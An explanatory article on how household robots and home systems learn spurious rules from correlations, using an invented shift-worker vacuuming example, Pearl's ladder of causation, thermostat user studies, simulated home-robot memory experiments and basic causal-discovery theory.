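# How robots learn false rules from patterns, and how they can find the causes

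## What goes wrong when a robot learns a pattern but not its cause?

A household robot learns largely from records, such as how noisy the rooms are at each hour, when the front door opens, and which of its past actions drew a complaint. A learning program searches these records for patterns and turns them into rules for acting. Some of these rules are spurious, meaning that they fit the observations so far but do not reflect what caused them, so they fail when circumstances change.

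Causal inference is the study of how to distinguish causes from regularities and what can be predicted once the causes are known. Much of its current mathematics comes from Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who won the 2011 Turing Award. *The relevance of causation in robotics* (Hellström, 2021) reviewed the field and found that roboticists seldom name causal concepts in their published work, although task planning and several common ways of training robots rely on causal assumptions.

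*The Book of Why* (Pearl and Mackenzie, 2018), a popular account of causal inference, gives the example of a house robot that turns on the vacuum cleaner while its owner is still asleep. The owner tells it, "You shouldn't have woken me up." The owner wants the robot to understand that the vacuuming was at fault, but not to conclude that it must never vacuum upstairs again. The complaint also applies to vacuuming downstairs, but not when the owner is awake or away from home, or when the cleaner has a silencer.

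None of these conditions is in the sentence. A person infers them from knowing that vacuum cleaners make noise, noise wakes people, and some people dislike being woken. Each exception breaks a particular step in this causal chain. A silencer removes the noise, an owner who is already awake can't be woken, and an owner who is out can't hear the vacuum cleaner. A robot that doesn't know the chain has only one bad event to generalise from, and it could base its rule on any feature of that event, such as the floor of the house, the hour, the weekday or the cleaning programme.

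The short passage states a requirement but gives no method. Robert Osazuwa Ness, a researcher at Microsoft, recalled on the SuperDataScience Podcast's *Causal AI* episode in 2025 that reading it made him want a book with the algorithms in it, which he then wrote.

### The shift worker's house

In an invented example of this error, a woman lives alone. She works day shifts for 20 days, when she sleeps from 23:00 to 07:00 and is out from 09:00 to 17:00. She then works night shifts for 8 days, when she sleeps from 08:00 to 16:00 and is out from 22:00 to 06:00. With the vacuum cleaner off, a microphone records background noise of 1 unit when she is asleep or out and 5 units when she is awake at home. For simplicity, each calendar day follows one timetable from midnight to midnight, a cleaning run takes less than an hour, and a run always wakes her if she is asleep.

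| Hours | Day shift (20 days) | Night shift (8 days) | Average noise over 28 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00:00–06:00 | asleep | out | 1.00 |
| 06:00–07:00 | asleep | awake at home | 2.14 |
| 07:00–08:00 | awake at home | awake at home | 5.00 |
| 08:00–09:00 | awake at home | asleep | 3.86 |
| 09:00–16:00 | out | asleep | 1.00 |
| 16:00–17:00 | out | awake at home | 2.14 |
| 17:00–22:00 | awake at home | awake at home | 5.00 |
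| 22:00–23:00 | awake at home | out | 3.86 |
| 23:00–24:00 | asleep | out | 1.00 |

Suppose the robot's rule is to run at hours that are loud on average, because people sleep when the house is quiet. It picks 19:00 and never wakes anybody. But the resident herself makes the noise in this house, so the loud hours are the ones when she is at home and awake, and the robot disturbs her on all 28 days.

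Suppose instead that the robot vacuums at noon on the first day, hears no complaint, and settles on noon. The rule works for 20 days. On day 21 the resident is asleep at noon, and the robot wakes her that day and on each of the next 7. If being woken once is worse than three and a half disturbed evenings, these 8 wakings are worse than the 28 disturbed evenings she would have had if the robot had vacuumed every evening.

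A robot that runs when the resident is out disturbs nobody. It can clean at noon while she works days and at 23:00 while she works nights. No fixed hour works as well, because she is out from 09:00 to 17:00 on one timetable and from 22:00 to 06:00 on the other, and these hours do not overlap. The least harmful fixed hour is 16:00, when she is out on 20 days and awake at home on 8. The average noise at that hour is a middling 2.14, so the robot would not find it by looking for loud or quiet hours.

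During the first 20 days, the noon rule and the empty-house rule lead to the same action at the same hour, so a good score on those days doesn't show which one the robot learned. The noon rule depends on the time of day, which predicted the resident's absence only while she worked days.

Quiet can mislead the robot in this house because it has two causes. The resident may be out, which is the best time to vacuum, or asleep, which is the worst. Over the 28 days, she spends 224 hours out, 224 asleep and 224 awake at home. The microphone therefore records 448 quiet hours, and she is asleep for half of them. A robot that vacuumed whenever the house was quiet would be wrong half the time.

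Averaging hides part of this. The average between 06:00 and 07:00 is 2.14 units, a level the microphone never recorded, because it combines 20 mornings of sleep with 8 mornings of breakfast. At noon, averaging hides nothing, since all 28 readings are 1 unit. A program that checked the noon readings for signs of change would find none on day 21, even though the resident has moved her sleep by nine hours. Only four of the day's 24 hourly noise readings differ as a result of the move. The house is made up, so its numbers don't measure how often real home systems go wrong.

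### The house as a causal graph

A causal graph is a diagram in which an arrow from one variable to another means that changing the first changes the second. Pearl and Mackenzie, in *The Book of Why*, suggest reading each arrow as a prediction about an experiment: if one could wiggle only the variable at the tail, the probability of the variable at the head would change. For the shift worker's house, leaving aside the annoyance of an awake resident, the arrows are these:

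- work shift → resident's state ← hour of day
- resident's state → background noise
- vacuuming → vacuum noise → waking ← resident's state

In the diagram, one arrow runs from the resident's state (asleep, out, or awake at home) to the background noise and another to waking, since only a sleeper can wake. The resident's state is a hidden state, meaning that the robot cannot observe it directly but it affects what the robot does observe. The microphone picks up the background noise, which is the same whether the resident is asleep or out.

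No arrow runs from the background noise to the resident's state. If the robot switched off a radio that she had left playing, that would not send her to work. A table of noise readings does not contain this fact. Hellström points out that if we define a cause as an event that makes another more likely, the definition is symmetric. In the house, quiet raises the probability that the resident is out from 1/3 to 1/2, and her being out raises the probability of quiet from 2/3 to 1, so each would count as a cause of the other.

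The noon rule adds an arrow from the hour of day to vacuuming. The hour now influences both the cleaner, through the robot's timer, and the resident's whereabouts, through her timetable. This makes the hour a confounder, a common cause of two variables that makes them vary together though neither causes the other. In the records of the first 20 days, the cleaner ran only while the house was empty. A program that learned from those records could conclude that vacuuming is harmless, when it did no harm only because it happened at an hour when the resident was out.

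A business can make the same mistake. Pearl and Mackenzie (2018), in *AI Can't Reason Why*, describe an imaginary drugstore that hands its pricing to a learning program. The program finds in the store's records that toothpaste sales never changed when the price did, so it recommends a higher price. Within a month, sales of toothpaste, dental floss and cookies have fallen. The former manager had changed prices only when competitors did, so customers couldn't save money by going elsewhere. When the program raised the price alone, they could. The old records were accurate, but they covered only price changes that competitors had also made, much as the robot's records cover only runs made in an empty house.

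On day 21 the relationship between the hour of day and the resident's state changes, but nothing else in the graph does. Vacuum cleaners still make noise and noise still wakes sleepers. Pearl and Mackenzie make this stability their main argument for causal graphs in *The Ladder of Causation*, a draft of their book's opening chapter. In their smallpox vaccination example, a safer vaccine and better hygiene would change every probability in the calculation but leave the arrows between vaccination, reaction, disease and death in place. After the change of shift, a robot with the right graph of the house would have to relearn only when the resident sleeps and when she is out. A robot with only the noon rule can't make this kind of partial repair, because the rule has no separate parts.

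The robot cannot tell from the graph that the shift has changed, and the graph itself may need to change. If a second person moves in, one variable for "the resident" no longer describes the house. Somebody also had to draw the graph. In *Reasoning with Cause and Effect*, Pearl (2002) separated two engineering questions: how a robot should acquire causal information from its environment, and how it should process what its programmer has told it. He mainly addressed the second. The graph of the shift worker's house assumes that the first has already been answered.

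### Seeing, doing and imagining

Pearl sorts questions about causes into three levels, which he calls the ladder of causation. The lowest level, seeing, covers what one observation indicates about another. The middle level, doing, covers what will happen if someone acts. The highest level, imagining, covers what would have happened if someone had acted differently. He and Mackenzie argue that each higher level needs information that the levels below it cannot provide. All three kinds of question come up in the house.

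Here is one about seeing. The microphone registers 1 unit at some hour picked at random from the 28 days; how likely is it that the resident is out? The answer is a conditional probability, and counting is enough to find it:

P(out | noise = 1) = 224 / 448 = 1/2

Now suppose the robot makes the house quiet by switching off the radio and the television. This is an intervention: it sets a variable from outside, as opposed to seeing it take that value. The notation is do(noise = 1). To work out the consequences, one erases every arrow that points into the noise variable, because the resident's state no longer determines it, and leaves the rest of the graph alone. Quiet then carries no information about where she is, and the probability falls back to the share of all hours that she spends out:

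P(out | do(noise = 1)) = 224 / 672 = 1/3

Pearl and Mackenzie's own illustration is a barometer. Seeing the needle fall makes a storm more likely, and pushing the needle down does not.

The robot more urgently needs to know what the cleaner will do. In the records of the first 20 days, the probability of waking, given that the cleaner is running, is 0. If the robot started the cleaner at a random hour, the probability would be 1/3, because the resident sleeps for 8 hours in 24. This difference matters as soon as the robot departs from the schedule that produced its records, even before the night shifts begin. If it tried 03:00 on day 5, for example, it would wake her. With the graph and her timetable, the robot could predict that result instead of having to wake her to learn it.

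The owner's complaint belongs to the level of imagining. "You shouldn't have" compares what happened with something that did not happen, and no experiment can run the same noon twice. The robot can still use the graph to assess the complaint. On day 21 it vacuums at noon and the resident wakes. From her waking, the robot infers that she was asleep, and it keeps that fact fixed. It then erases the arrow into vacuuming, sets vacuuming to "off", and works out what would have followed. Without the noise she sleeps until 16:00, so the vacuuming woke her. The robot can check other alternatives the same way. Vacuuming at 23:00 instead would not have woken her, because she would have been at work. Vacuuming in the kitchen at noon would still have woken her if the sound carries to the bedroom.

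Such reasoning can also clear the robot of blame. In the draft chapter, Pearl and Mackenzie use the example of a firing squad of two soldiers who shoot on the same order. If one had held his fire, the other's bullet would still have killed the prisoner. Similarly, if a courier had rung the doorbell loudly enough to wake the resident just as the cleaner started, she would have woken even with the cleaner off. A robot that learned only from the timing of complaints would still mark noon as a mistake that day, although the reason had little to do with the cleaner.

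In 2018 Pearl and Mackenzie placed the learning machines of the day on the level of seeing. The draft chapter says that a system cannot answer questions about interventions as long as it has only passive observations and no causal model. This limit need not apply to a robot, since it moves things and can vary what it does. The claim is also eight years old, and after ChatGPT and GPT-4 arrived, Mackenzie (2023), in *Judea Pearl, AI, and Causality*, asked Pearl whether his assessment had changed. The arithmetic of the house example still holds. However large or capable a program is, if it knows only how often quiet goes with absence, it can get 1/2 but not 1/3, because 1/3 also depends on which one causes the other.

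### Dividing the record by cause

An average can completely hide opposite effects. Hellström imagines a medicine that makes every man healthier and every woman sicker. In a randomised trial with equal numbers of men and women, its average effect would be zero, although it affected everyone who took it. The quiet hours in the shift worker's house are similar. If vacuuming an empty house counts as a gain and vacuuming beside a sleeper counts as an equal loss, the average value of vacuuming over all 448 quiet hours is zero.

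The remedy is to divide a record of observations by what produced each part, instead of averaging over the whole. This can be described as "segmentation by cause", though that is not an established technical term. In the house, it means sorting the 672 hours into three piles by the resident's state. The right action in each pile is then obvious and stays the same when the shifts change. Other ways of sorting fail because they mix these states. The noon hours contain 20 absences and 8 sleeps, and the quiet hours contain 224 of each. Finer piles, such as one for each weekday and quarter-hour, don't help either, because the resident's employer decides when the shift changes, and those changes don't follow the calendar.

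Splitting data into more groups does not always give a more accurate answer. Pearl and Mackenzie show this with two invented drug studies that contain identical numbers. In one, women mostly choose to take the drug and men mostly do not. Among women, the rate of heart attacks is 5 per cent without the drug and 7.5 per cent with it; among men, it is 30 per cent without and 40 per cent with. Pooling all the patients makes the drug look beneficial because the people who took it were mostly women, who have fewer heart attacks. Separating the sexes and then weighting them equally correctly shows that the drug raises the rate from 17.5 to 23.75 per cent. In the other study, the two groups are patients with high and low blood pressure, measured after treatment with a drug meant to lower it. Here the pooled figures are correct, because the drug works by lowering blood pressure and separating the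 groups would remove that effect. Since the numbers are the same in both studies, choosing the correct analysis requires knowing the process that generated them.

The robot faces the same choice in deciding when to record the resident's state. If it records her state just before each run, it correctly files the 8 bad noons under sleep. If it records her state just afterwards, the cleaner has already woken her, so the robot files all 8 noons under "awake at home" and has no record of vacuuming while she slept.

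To tell hours of sleep from hours of absence, the robot needs an observation that differs between them, and the noise at noon does not. A front door sensor would work, because the last use of the door before noon is a departure at 09:00 on the day shift and an arrival at 06:00 on the night shift. With a routine this regular, even the microphone would work, because it registers 5 units between 08:00 and 09:00 on day shifts and 1 unit on night shifts. By noon on day 21, the robot has already had that microphone reading for three hours, but the noon rule doesn't use it. In a real house the reading would be weaker evidence, since a quiet hour at 08:00 can equally mean that the resident left early for work.

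## Do home systems make this mistake with people's routines?

Some home systems do make this mistake. The clearest case from a real home is a thermostat that treated a family's temporary adjustment as a lasting preference. Researchers have measured the problem in more detail in simulated households, where they know the true cause of every change and can read what the robot stored. Neither kind of evidence shows how often household robots make this mistake in real homes.

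### What thermostats learn from residents

Researchers have tried to run houses from their residents' habits since at least the 1990s. Mozer, Vidmar and Dodier (1996) described the Neurothermostat, a controller that switches a furnace on and off, weighing the residents' comfort against the cost of energy. Because heating a house takes time, the controller has to predict when people will be home. It does this with a model of occupancy patterns that combines a neural network with a look-up table, and it uses a second model to predict how the house and furnace will respond. The occupancy model predicts when people will be home but not why, so a new job or a week of flu would show up only as a run of wrong predictions.

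Mozer also installed adaptive systems in his own home for several months. *Learning from a Learning Thermostat* (Yang and Newman, 2013) highlights his conclusion that such a house has to show its occupants how it works so that they can respond sensibly when it fails.

Yang and Newman studied the Nest, which went on sale in 2011 and was the first mass-market thermostat in the United States to use machine learning. They interviewed 23 people from 19 households in 2012, and ten of the households also kept diaries for three weeks. The Nest's Auto-Schedule feature built a heating and cooling timetable from the temperature changes people made. It took about a week to produce a first timetable and kept revising it afterwards.

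One man was content with his Nest thermostat in February 2012 but was thinking of uninstalling it by August. His pregnant daughter, who disliked hot weather, had been visiting, and the family turned the temperature down for her. He said the thermostat then assumed "you're going to want to do this every day." It had received only the new setting and the time, not the reason for the change. Other participants were also surprised that the Nest could not distinguish routines it should learn from adjustments it should ignore. Yang and Newman proposed "exception flagging" as one remedy.

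These reports come from people living with the device, so they are good evidence that the problem occurs but poor evidence of how common it is. In 18 of the 19 households the main user was a man, and most participants were technically skilled and fairly affluent. Users could view and edit the timetable the thermostat had learned, and Yang and Newman reviewed weekly screenshots of it from the diary households. But the manufacturer had not published the details of its algorithm, so the researchers could not check how the thermostat turned a temperature change into a timetable entry. Most participants were satisfied with the Nest overall, largely because their previous thermostats had been much worse.

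Another feature, Auto-Away, changed the temperature when a motion sensor on the wall unit had detected no movement for about two hours. The residents may be out, but they may also be asleep or in another room. This is the same ambiguity as with the quiet at noon in the shift worker's house, except that here a wrong guess leaves someone too hot or too cold.

### A routine that changes and comes back

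*How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?* (Wang and Srivastava, 2026) tests robot memories in simulated homes with two or three residents, eight or nine rooms and 76 to 104 objects. Several times a day, the robot is asked where an object is and can check up to three rooms to find it. In each room it checks, it records every object and its exact location, the time, and the names of any residents present.

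Life in the simulated home is normal for the first 13 days. On day 14 one resident falls ill and stays home for ten days, which changes where that person's things are likely to be. For example, a glass becomes more likely to be on the bedroom nightstand than in the kitchen. Normal life resumes on day 24. In a longer version of the simulation, the same resident falls ill again on days 32 to 41. The illness is a hidden state because the robot is not told about it.

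Wang and Srivastava compared five kinds of memory. The simplest, "last-seen", lists every room where the robot has found an object, most recent first, and the robot searches in that order. The other four use a language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT. In the "claim store", the model writes notes about the home and gives each one a condition under which it should hold. The "ACE-style playbook", adapted from a published method, also consists of notes, which the model adds to, rewrites and merges. "History and notes" gives the model its notes and up to forty of the robot's latest sightings of the object. "History only" gives it the sightings without notes. The model revises its notes once a night.

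The scores below cover all questions in ten households over 31 days, 2,480 questions for each method.

| Method | What guides the search | First room right (%) | Found within three rooms (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| History and notes | sightings and notes | 85.6 | 96.6 |
| History only | sightings | 85.2 | 95.9 |
| Last-seen | list of rooms | 82.1 | 95.0 |
| Claim store | notes | 77.0 | 86.9 |
| ACE-style playbook | notes | 76.0 | 85.3 |

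The differences among the top three are too small to be reliable. The notes helped somewhat, because the claim store scored more than 20 points lower when the model could not read them. But a plain list of rooms did better than notes alone, and adding notes to the full record made no measurable difference. The list did better partly because the robot updates it after every room it opens. A version of last-seen that updated only at night matched the claim store at choosing the first room.

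These averages include many days when nothing changed. On the first day of the illness, every method chose the right first room for only about a third of the questions about objects that had moved. In the preceding days, the last-seen method and the history-and-notes method had each done so for over 80 per cent. All the methods recovered before the illness ended, but their accuracy fell sharply again when the resident got better, and both falls are typical of spurious rules.

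The recovery came from finding objects in their new places. On 20 of the 2,480 questions, the robot had not yet seen the object in its new place with either last-seen or history and notes, and each method was right only about 16 per cent of the time. This is a very small sample, but it gives no sign that the language model noticed one displaced object, suspected illness and guessed where the others would be. The model did help after a wrong first guess. On the first day of illness, the robot found 57 per cent of the moved objects within three rooms using history and notes, against 24 per cent using last-seen.

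The second illness shows whether the robot kept anything useful from the first. In three households with 24 questions a day, Wang and Srivastava followed 14 objects that changed rooms. For each method, they measured how many percentage points first-room accuracy fell below its average over the four preceding days.

| Method | Fall on day 14 | Fall on day 32 |
|---|---|---|
| Last-seen | 59 | 31 |
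| History only | 47 | 25 |
| History and notes | 57 | 29 |
| Claim store | 51 | 48 |
| ACE-style playbook | 66 | 63 |

Methods that kept the sightings did roughly twice as well the second time, while those that kept only notes hardly improved. Last-seen can improve without representing illness. Suppose its list for the glass has the kitchen first and the bedroom second, with the bedroom left over from the first illness. On day 32 the robot tries the kitchen, then the bedroom, finds the glass there and moves the bedroom to the top. When asked about the glass again that day, it goes straight to the bedroom.

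To check that the old sightings were responsible, Wang and Srivastava reran the test without anything the robot saw on days 14 to 23. Last-seen's fall on day 32 grew to 61 points, about as large as on day 14. The two history methods lost part of their improvement, but the margins of error were wide. There were only 4 to 11 questions per household about these objects on day 32, so the direction of the effect is more reliable than its size.

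A list with no information about causes does well in this simulation partly because a wrong guess does little harm. The robot opens another door and tries again. A robot that vacuums beside a sleeping resident, however, discovers its mistake by waking her, and it can't undo that by going elsewhere. The list also does well because the simulated robot saw many moved objects in their new rooms within hours, so it could relearn quickly instead of having to remember.

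### What the systems recorded

The homes were simulated, so Wang and Srivastava could compare the robots' notes with the real reason for each change. On night 31, a week after the resident had recovered, the three note-writing methods had 426 notes across the ten households that placed an object where it had gone during the illness.

| Condition attached to the note | Number of notes |
|---|---|
| A time of day | 238 |
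| "Always" | 133 |
| A person being home | 12 |
| Some other condition | 43 |

None of the 426 notes mentioned sickness. The 12 that mentioned someone being home all came from one household and one method, and people are home on healthy days too. Like the noon rule in the shift worker's house, the 238 notes with a time of day link the change to the time, which happened to fit while the resident was ill.

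The wording of the instructions does not fully explain this. For the claim store, the model was prompted to say where things are kept, which makes an inventory likely. For history and notes, it was prompted to write down what it had worked out about the people in the home, yet that method still produced 142 of the 426 notes and never recorded that somebody was ill.

Updating the notes could also erase what the robot had learned. One claim-store note tracked the sick resident's glass to the bedroom and back. By night 31 the model had removed the bedroom from the note and changed the note's condition to "always". Wang and Srivastava argue that a system that keeps only summaries has to choose what to save before it knows what will matter. Keeping the raw sightings took less than 75 kilobytes a day.

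Programs that look for routines in sensor data, rather than writing notes about objects, also tend to leave out the reasons for those routines. *DISCOVER* (Karpekov, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings from three real homes, made over 58 to 220 days with motion and temperature sensors and, in two homes, door sensors. Its program treats a stream of sensor events somewhat like text. It takes stretches of 20 consecutive events, hides 15 per cent of each and trains a neural network to fill in the gaps. The trained network gives similar stretches similar numerical descriptions, which the program uses to sort the stretches into 20 groups. People then watch five examples from each group replayed on a floor plan and choose a label, such as "movement near stove".

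The groups capture real regularities. When Karpekov and colleagues matched them to existing activity labels for these homes, the result came within three percentage points of the best conventionally trained program in two homes and beat it in the third. But people can repeat the same movement for different reasons in different homes. In one home, sitting in the office armchair mostly meant relaxing, because it had the best view of the television, while in another it meant work. A robot therefore cannot determine from this habit alone whether it may start the vacuum cleaner.

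The program can also measure a change in routine without identifying its cause. In one home, Karpekov and colleagues compared a week in late November with a week in late December. The resident spent less time in the living room armchairs and more in the television room, and used the stove less and the refrigerator more. The researchers said explicitly that they were measuring the change regardless of its cause, and noted that the holidays made these weeks a poor choice for clinical interpretation. Visitors, illness or a broken stove could all produce a similar record, but they would lead to different predictions for January.

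Their accuracy test also does not measure how well the program handles a new routine. They picked the test days at random from the whole recording because, in some homes, the last days fell in the holiday season, when residents behave differently, and testing only on those days would have lowered the scores. Random selection was sensible for comparing programs, but it meant that the training data could include other days from the same holiday period.

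The program also ignores the time of day and the day of the week, so it cannot distinguish daytime from night-time trips to the bathroom, which Karpekov and colleagues list as a limitation. Ignoring the time might help in the shift worker's case, because her walk to bed would look the same at 08:00 as at 23:00. The pattern would then still hold after her shift changed, but the robot would still have no information about her job.

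### Giving the system the missing reason

If the robot cannot find the cause, a person could supply it. Wang and Srivastava tried this with history and notes in eight runs covering six households. On night 13, just before the illness began, they told the model in one sentence that a resident was sick and staying home, and asked what would change.

In all eight runs, the model predicted which rooms the resident's belongings would move to before it had seen any of them move. The next day, the robot received 59 questions about those belongings, and in 47 cases the object was in a room the model had predicted. The worst run scored 3 out of 6 and the best 11 out of 11. A prediction could include more than one room, so these figures are not directly comparable with the first-room scores. But they show that the model could reason from an illness to its consequences once it was told about the illness.

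The model was much worse at keeping the explanation. In the best run, it had predicted that a resident named Tomas would have his laptop, mug and charger in the bedroom or living room. On the first day of his illness, the robot saw him once in the office. That night the model deleted the idea that he was unwell. In the same update, it recorded that his glass had been on the bedroom nightstand from 08:07 to 15:12. The glass was never there in his normal routine, so this was strong evidence that something had changed, but the model stored it as an ordinary fact about the glass.

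Three of the eight runs stopped using the illness as a condition within three nights. Four more stopped between nights 17 and 28, and one never did. The resident was well from day 24, so dropping the condition late in that period could have been a reasonable way to describe the present, but it would still have discarded an explanation that could help if he fell ill again. In seven runs, the model took a sighting that supported the explanation, recorded it as a permanent fact, and weakened or removed the explanation in the same update.

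The design of the nightly update probably contributed. The model received that day's sightings and its existing notes, but not the sightings from earlier days. It could accumulate evidence across nights only by writing it in the notes, which it mostly did not do. Wang and Srivastava do not claim that this explains why the notes failed to help during the second illness. They tested one language model, Qwen3.8-27B, with extended reasoning switched off, and the robot's perception was perfect. The only change of routine was an illness that recurred in the same resident. Another model, or an update that could consult the full record, might keep the cause for longer.

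With a fixed description of the household, a system would not have to rely on the model to keep the reason in its own notes. *SmartBench* (Zou, Yan and colleagues, 2026) includes such descriptions in a test of whether language models can spot when something is wrong in a home. Its 4,400 samples, half of them normal, consist of 2,000 snapshots of a home's devices at one moment and 2,400 sequences of events, such as a tap turning on and then the front door sensor detecting movement. Each sequence comes with a short household profile, for example an office worker living alone, a family on holiday or a night-shift worker. The benchmark's list of household states also includes having a newborn.

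Zou and colleagues took examples of normal behaviour from recordings of real homes and had the language model GPT-5 write more. They created all the anomalies by making small edits to normal samples, such as delaying or removing an event. A model has to detect whether a sample contains an anomaly, identify the devices responsible and explain the problem.

Zou and colleagues report an F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of anomalies that the model catches. On the sequences, the best score was 67.6 per cent, from Gemini 2.5 Pro. That is barely better than a program that always raises the alarm. Since half the samples are anomalous, such a program would be right half the time and catch everything, for an F1 score of:

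2 × 0.5 × 1 / (0.5 + 1) = 66.7 per cent

Gemini 2.5 Pro came close to this in practice, raising false alarms on 78.2 per cent of the normal sequences. GPT-5 raised them on 22.2 per cent but caught fewer than half of the anomalies. The models' explanations were also weak. Another language model scored them from 1 to 5 by comparing them with explanations written by people, and Zou and colleagues counted 4 or more as valid. The best average on the sequences was 3.19. All the models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer ones may do better.

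These results do not show whether the models used the household profiles. Zou and colleagues examined overall accuracy, explanations, model size, shortened inputs and the effect of adding worked examples, but did not compare performance with and without a profile. Many of the anomalies were device faults, which a model could detect without information about the residents' working hours. A direct test would keep the events the same and change only the profile. For example, lights and cooking at 03:00 might be ordinary for a night worker but unusual for an office worker. A model that gave the same answer for both households would not be using the profile.

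## Why does more data of the same kind not correct the rule?

A longer record doesn't help a robot choose between two rules that give the same answer for everything in it. In the first 20 days in the shift worker's house, the resident is out only from 09:00 to 17:00 each day. Suppose the robot can detect whether she is in with a front door sensor. It could then follow a clock rule, "run between 09:00 and 17:00", or a presence rule, "run when she is out". Of the 480 hours in those 20 days, both rules allow the same 160 and forbid the same 320, and neither makes a mistake. After 2,000 such days the record would hold 48,000 hours, and both rules would still fit every one of them.

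Errors in the record don't break the tie. Suppose somebody marks each hour as suitable or unsuitable for vacuuming and gets 5 per cent of them wrong. Both rules then disagree with the record in exactly the same hours. Bayes' rule gives the effect on a program that is weighing the two:

odds after the record = odds before × P(record | presence rule) / P(record | clock rule)

Every day-shift hour contributes a factor of 1 to the ratio, so the odds never move.

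One night-shift day is enough to change the odds. The resident is out at entirely different hours that day, so the clock rule and the presence rule give different answers for 16 of the 24 hours, and the clock rule is wrong for all 16. Even if 5 per cent of the marks are wrong, one correctly marked hour from the 16 multiplies the odds in favour of the presence rule by 0.95/0.05 = 19, and two multiply them by 361.

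A longer record does reduce chance errors, but the estimate may then settle on the wrong number. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of causal methods for robots and programs that learn by trial and reward, show where the gap comes from. Let A be the action, R the result and u a hidden condition that influences both. Leaving out whatever else the robot observes, the averages are:

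- seeing the action: E[R | A = a] = Σ E[R | a, u] P(u | a)
- taking the action: E[R | do(A = a)] = Σ E[R | a, u] P(u)

The sums run over the values of u and differ only in the last factor. That difference is why the chance of waking the resident was 0 in the robot's day-shift records but 1/3 for a run at a random hour. More runs at noon would make the estimate of 0 more precise. In the survey's example, a doctor prescribes aggressive treatment after sensing that a patient's condition is severe, so the records link the treatment with bad outcomes even if it helps.

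### What decides between rules that fit equally well

If the data don't determine which rule a network learns, something in the training procedure does. In *Fidelity-Aware Data Composition for Robust Robot Generalization*, Tong, Chen and colleagues (2025) draw on earlier work by Hermann and colleagues to explain the result by availability, meaning how easily a network can extract a feature from its input. In a picking task, the robot should use the object's shape and position, but a background texture that always appears with the object may be easier to extract. The network may then rely on the texture even if the shape is the better predictor.

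A very small model shows how this can happen. Let the presence feature be +1 when the resident is out and −1 when she is home, and let the clock feature be +3 and −3 at the same hours, so that it carries the same information in larger numbers. The model multiplies each feature by a weight and adds the results, aiming for +1 when she is out and −1 when she is home. Training starts both weights at zero and repeatedly changes each in proportion to the remaining error and the size of its input. The clock's weight therefore grows three times as fast. Training stops when the error reaches zero, with weights of 0.1 for presence and 0.3 for the clock:

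0.1 × 1 + 0.3 × 3 = 1

The clock feature now contributes nine-tenths of the model's output on day-shift days. At noon on day 21, the presence feature switches to −1 and the clock feature stays at +3. The output is −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8, so the model still predicts that she is out. Adding any number of day-shift days would not change the weights, because the model already makes no error on those days.

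In a real network, how easily a feature can be extracted depends on more than the size of a number. The time of day is a single reading, whereas presence depends on which way somebody last went through the door, perhaps hours earlier. A network can also learn to rely on the easier feature when it is a slightly worse predictor. If the resident stayed home ill on one working day in 100, the clock rule would be wrong for 8 hours out of 2,400, or a third of one per cent, so a program would gain very little accuracy by learning the harder rule.

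### Different causes, identical statistics

Recording more variables and searching for the causal graph that produced them may help the program, but only up to a point, because quite different graphs can imply the same statistics. Climenhaga, Desautels and Ramsey (2021), in *Causal Inference from Noise*, give the example of smoking, tar in the lungs and lung cancer. Suppose smoking and cancer are correlated overall but uncorrelated among people with the same amount of tar. Smoking might cause tar, which causes cancer; cancer might cause tar, which causes smoking; or tar might cause both smoking and cancer. Only background knowledge rules out the last two.

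The general case needs three variables. "Independent" here means that knowing one variable does not change the probabilities of the other.

| Graph | X and Z overall | X and Z once Y is known |
|---|---|---|
| X → Y → Z | dependent | independent |
| X ← Y → Z | dependent | independent |
| X ← Y ← Z | dependent | independent |
| X → Y ← Z | independent | dependent |

A causal graph lets us write the probability of any combination of values as a product, with one factor for each variable given its direct causes. For the first three graphs, the products are equal:

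P(x) P(y | x) P(z | y) = P(y) P(x | y) P(z | y) = P(z) P(y | z) P(x | y)

The three factorizations are equal because P(x) P(y | x) and P(y) P(x | y) both equal P(x, y), and the same holds for y and z. All three graphs can produce the same tables of frequencies, so counting more cases can't distinguish them.

The fourth graph, in which two arrows meet, is different. In the shift worker's house, the work shift and the hour both influence the resident's state. Knowing the hour alone doesn't help us infer the shift, because at every hour, 8 of the 28 days are night-shift days. But if we also know that she is asleep, we can infer the shift from the hour. She is working nights if she is asleep at noon, and days if she is asleep at 03:00.

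Graphs are Markov equivalent if they imply the same independences. This happens when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same cases of two unconnected causes pointing to a shared effect. With only two variables, X → Y and Y → X are equivalent.

To infer a graph from independences, we also need to assume faithfulness, which means that every independence in the data follows from the graph and none comes from influences that happen to balance exactly. If the probabilities in a graph were random numbers, an exact balance would have zero probability. But people make timetables, and the resident's timetable breaks the assumption because she spends 8 hours asleep, 8 out and 8 awake at home on either shift. A program that compared shift with state and ignored the hour would find no association, although the shift largely determines what she is doing at noon. Many programs that search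 for graphs would therefore delete the arrow from shift to state.

### When watching does reveal the direction

Timing, like meeting arrows, can help show which of two things causes the other. Climenhaga and colleagues point out that air is warmer at three in the afternoon than at nine in the morning, although the sun is equally strong. This lag fits the sun warming the air better than the reverse. But order in time can also mislead a home robot. If a resident gets up every morning, switches on the hall light and then starts the coffee machine, the light always comes before the coffee but doesn't cause it.

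The main argument of Climenhaga and colleagues concerns noise, or random variation. They imagine two computers, X and Y, each displaying a number. Either X controls Y and sends it double X's number, or Y controls X and sends it half of Y's number. If the link works perfectly, no series of readings can show which computer is in control. But if an occasional glitch makes the receiving computer's number 1 too high or 1 too low, the readings can show it. For example, X can display 4 while Y displays 9 if X is in control, since 2 × 4 + 1 = 9, but not if Y is in control, because X would then have to display 3.5, 4.5 or 5.5.

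A hidden third computer might control both X and Y. In that version, a further reading shows 3 on X and 4 on Y. If X controlled Y, Y would have to show 5, 6 or 7, so this reading rules out control by X. Neither computer can then be controlling the other, so the hidden one must control both.

These puzzles assume that we know the possible formulas. In a more realistic puzzle, the effect is an unknown function of the cause plus noise that follows a bell curve. Climenhaga and colleagues generated 250,000 points with y = x + x³ plus such noise. The y values at a fixed x formed a bell curve, but the x values at a fixed y did not, which identifies x as the cause. This method fails if the function is a straight line and both x and the noise follow bell curves, because both directions then fit equally well.

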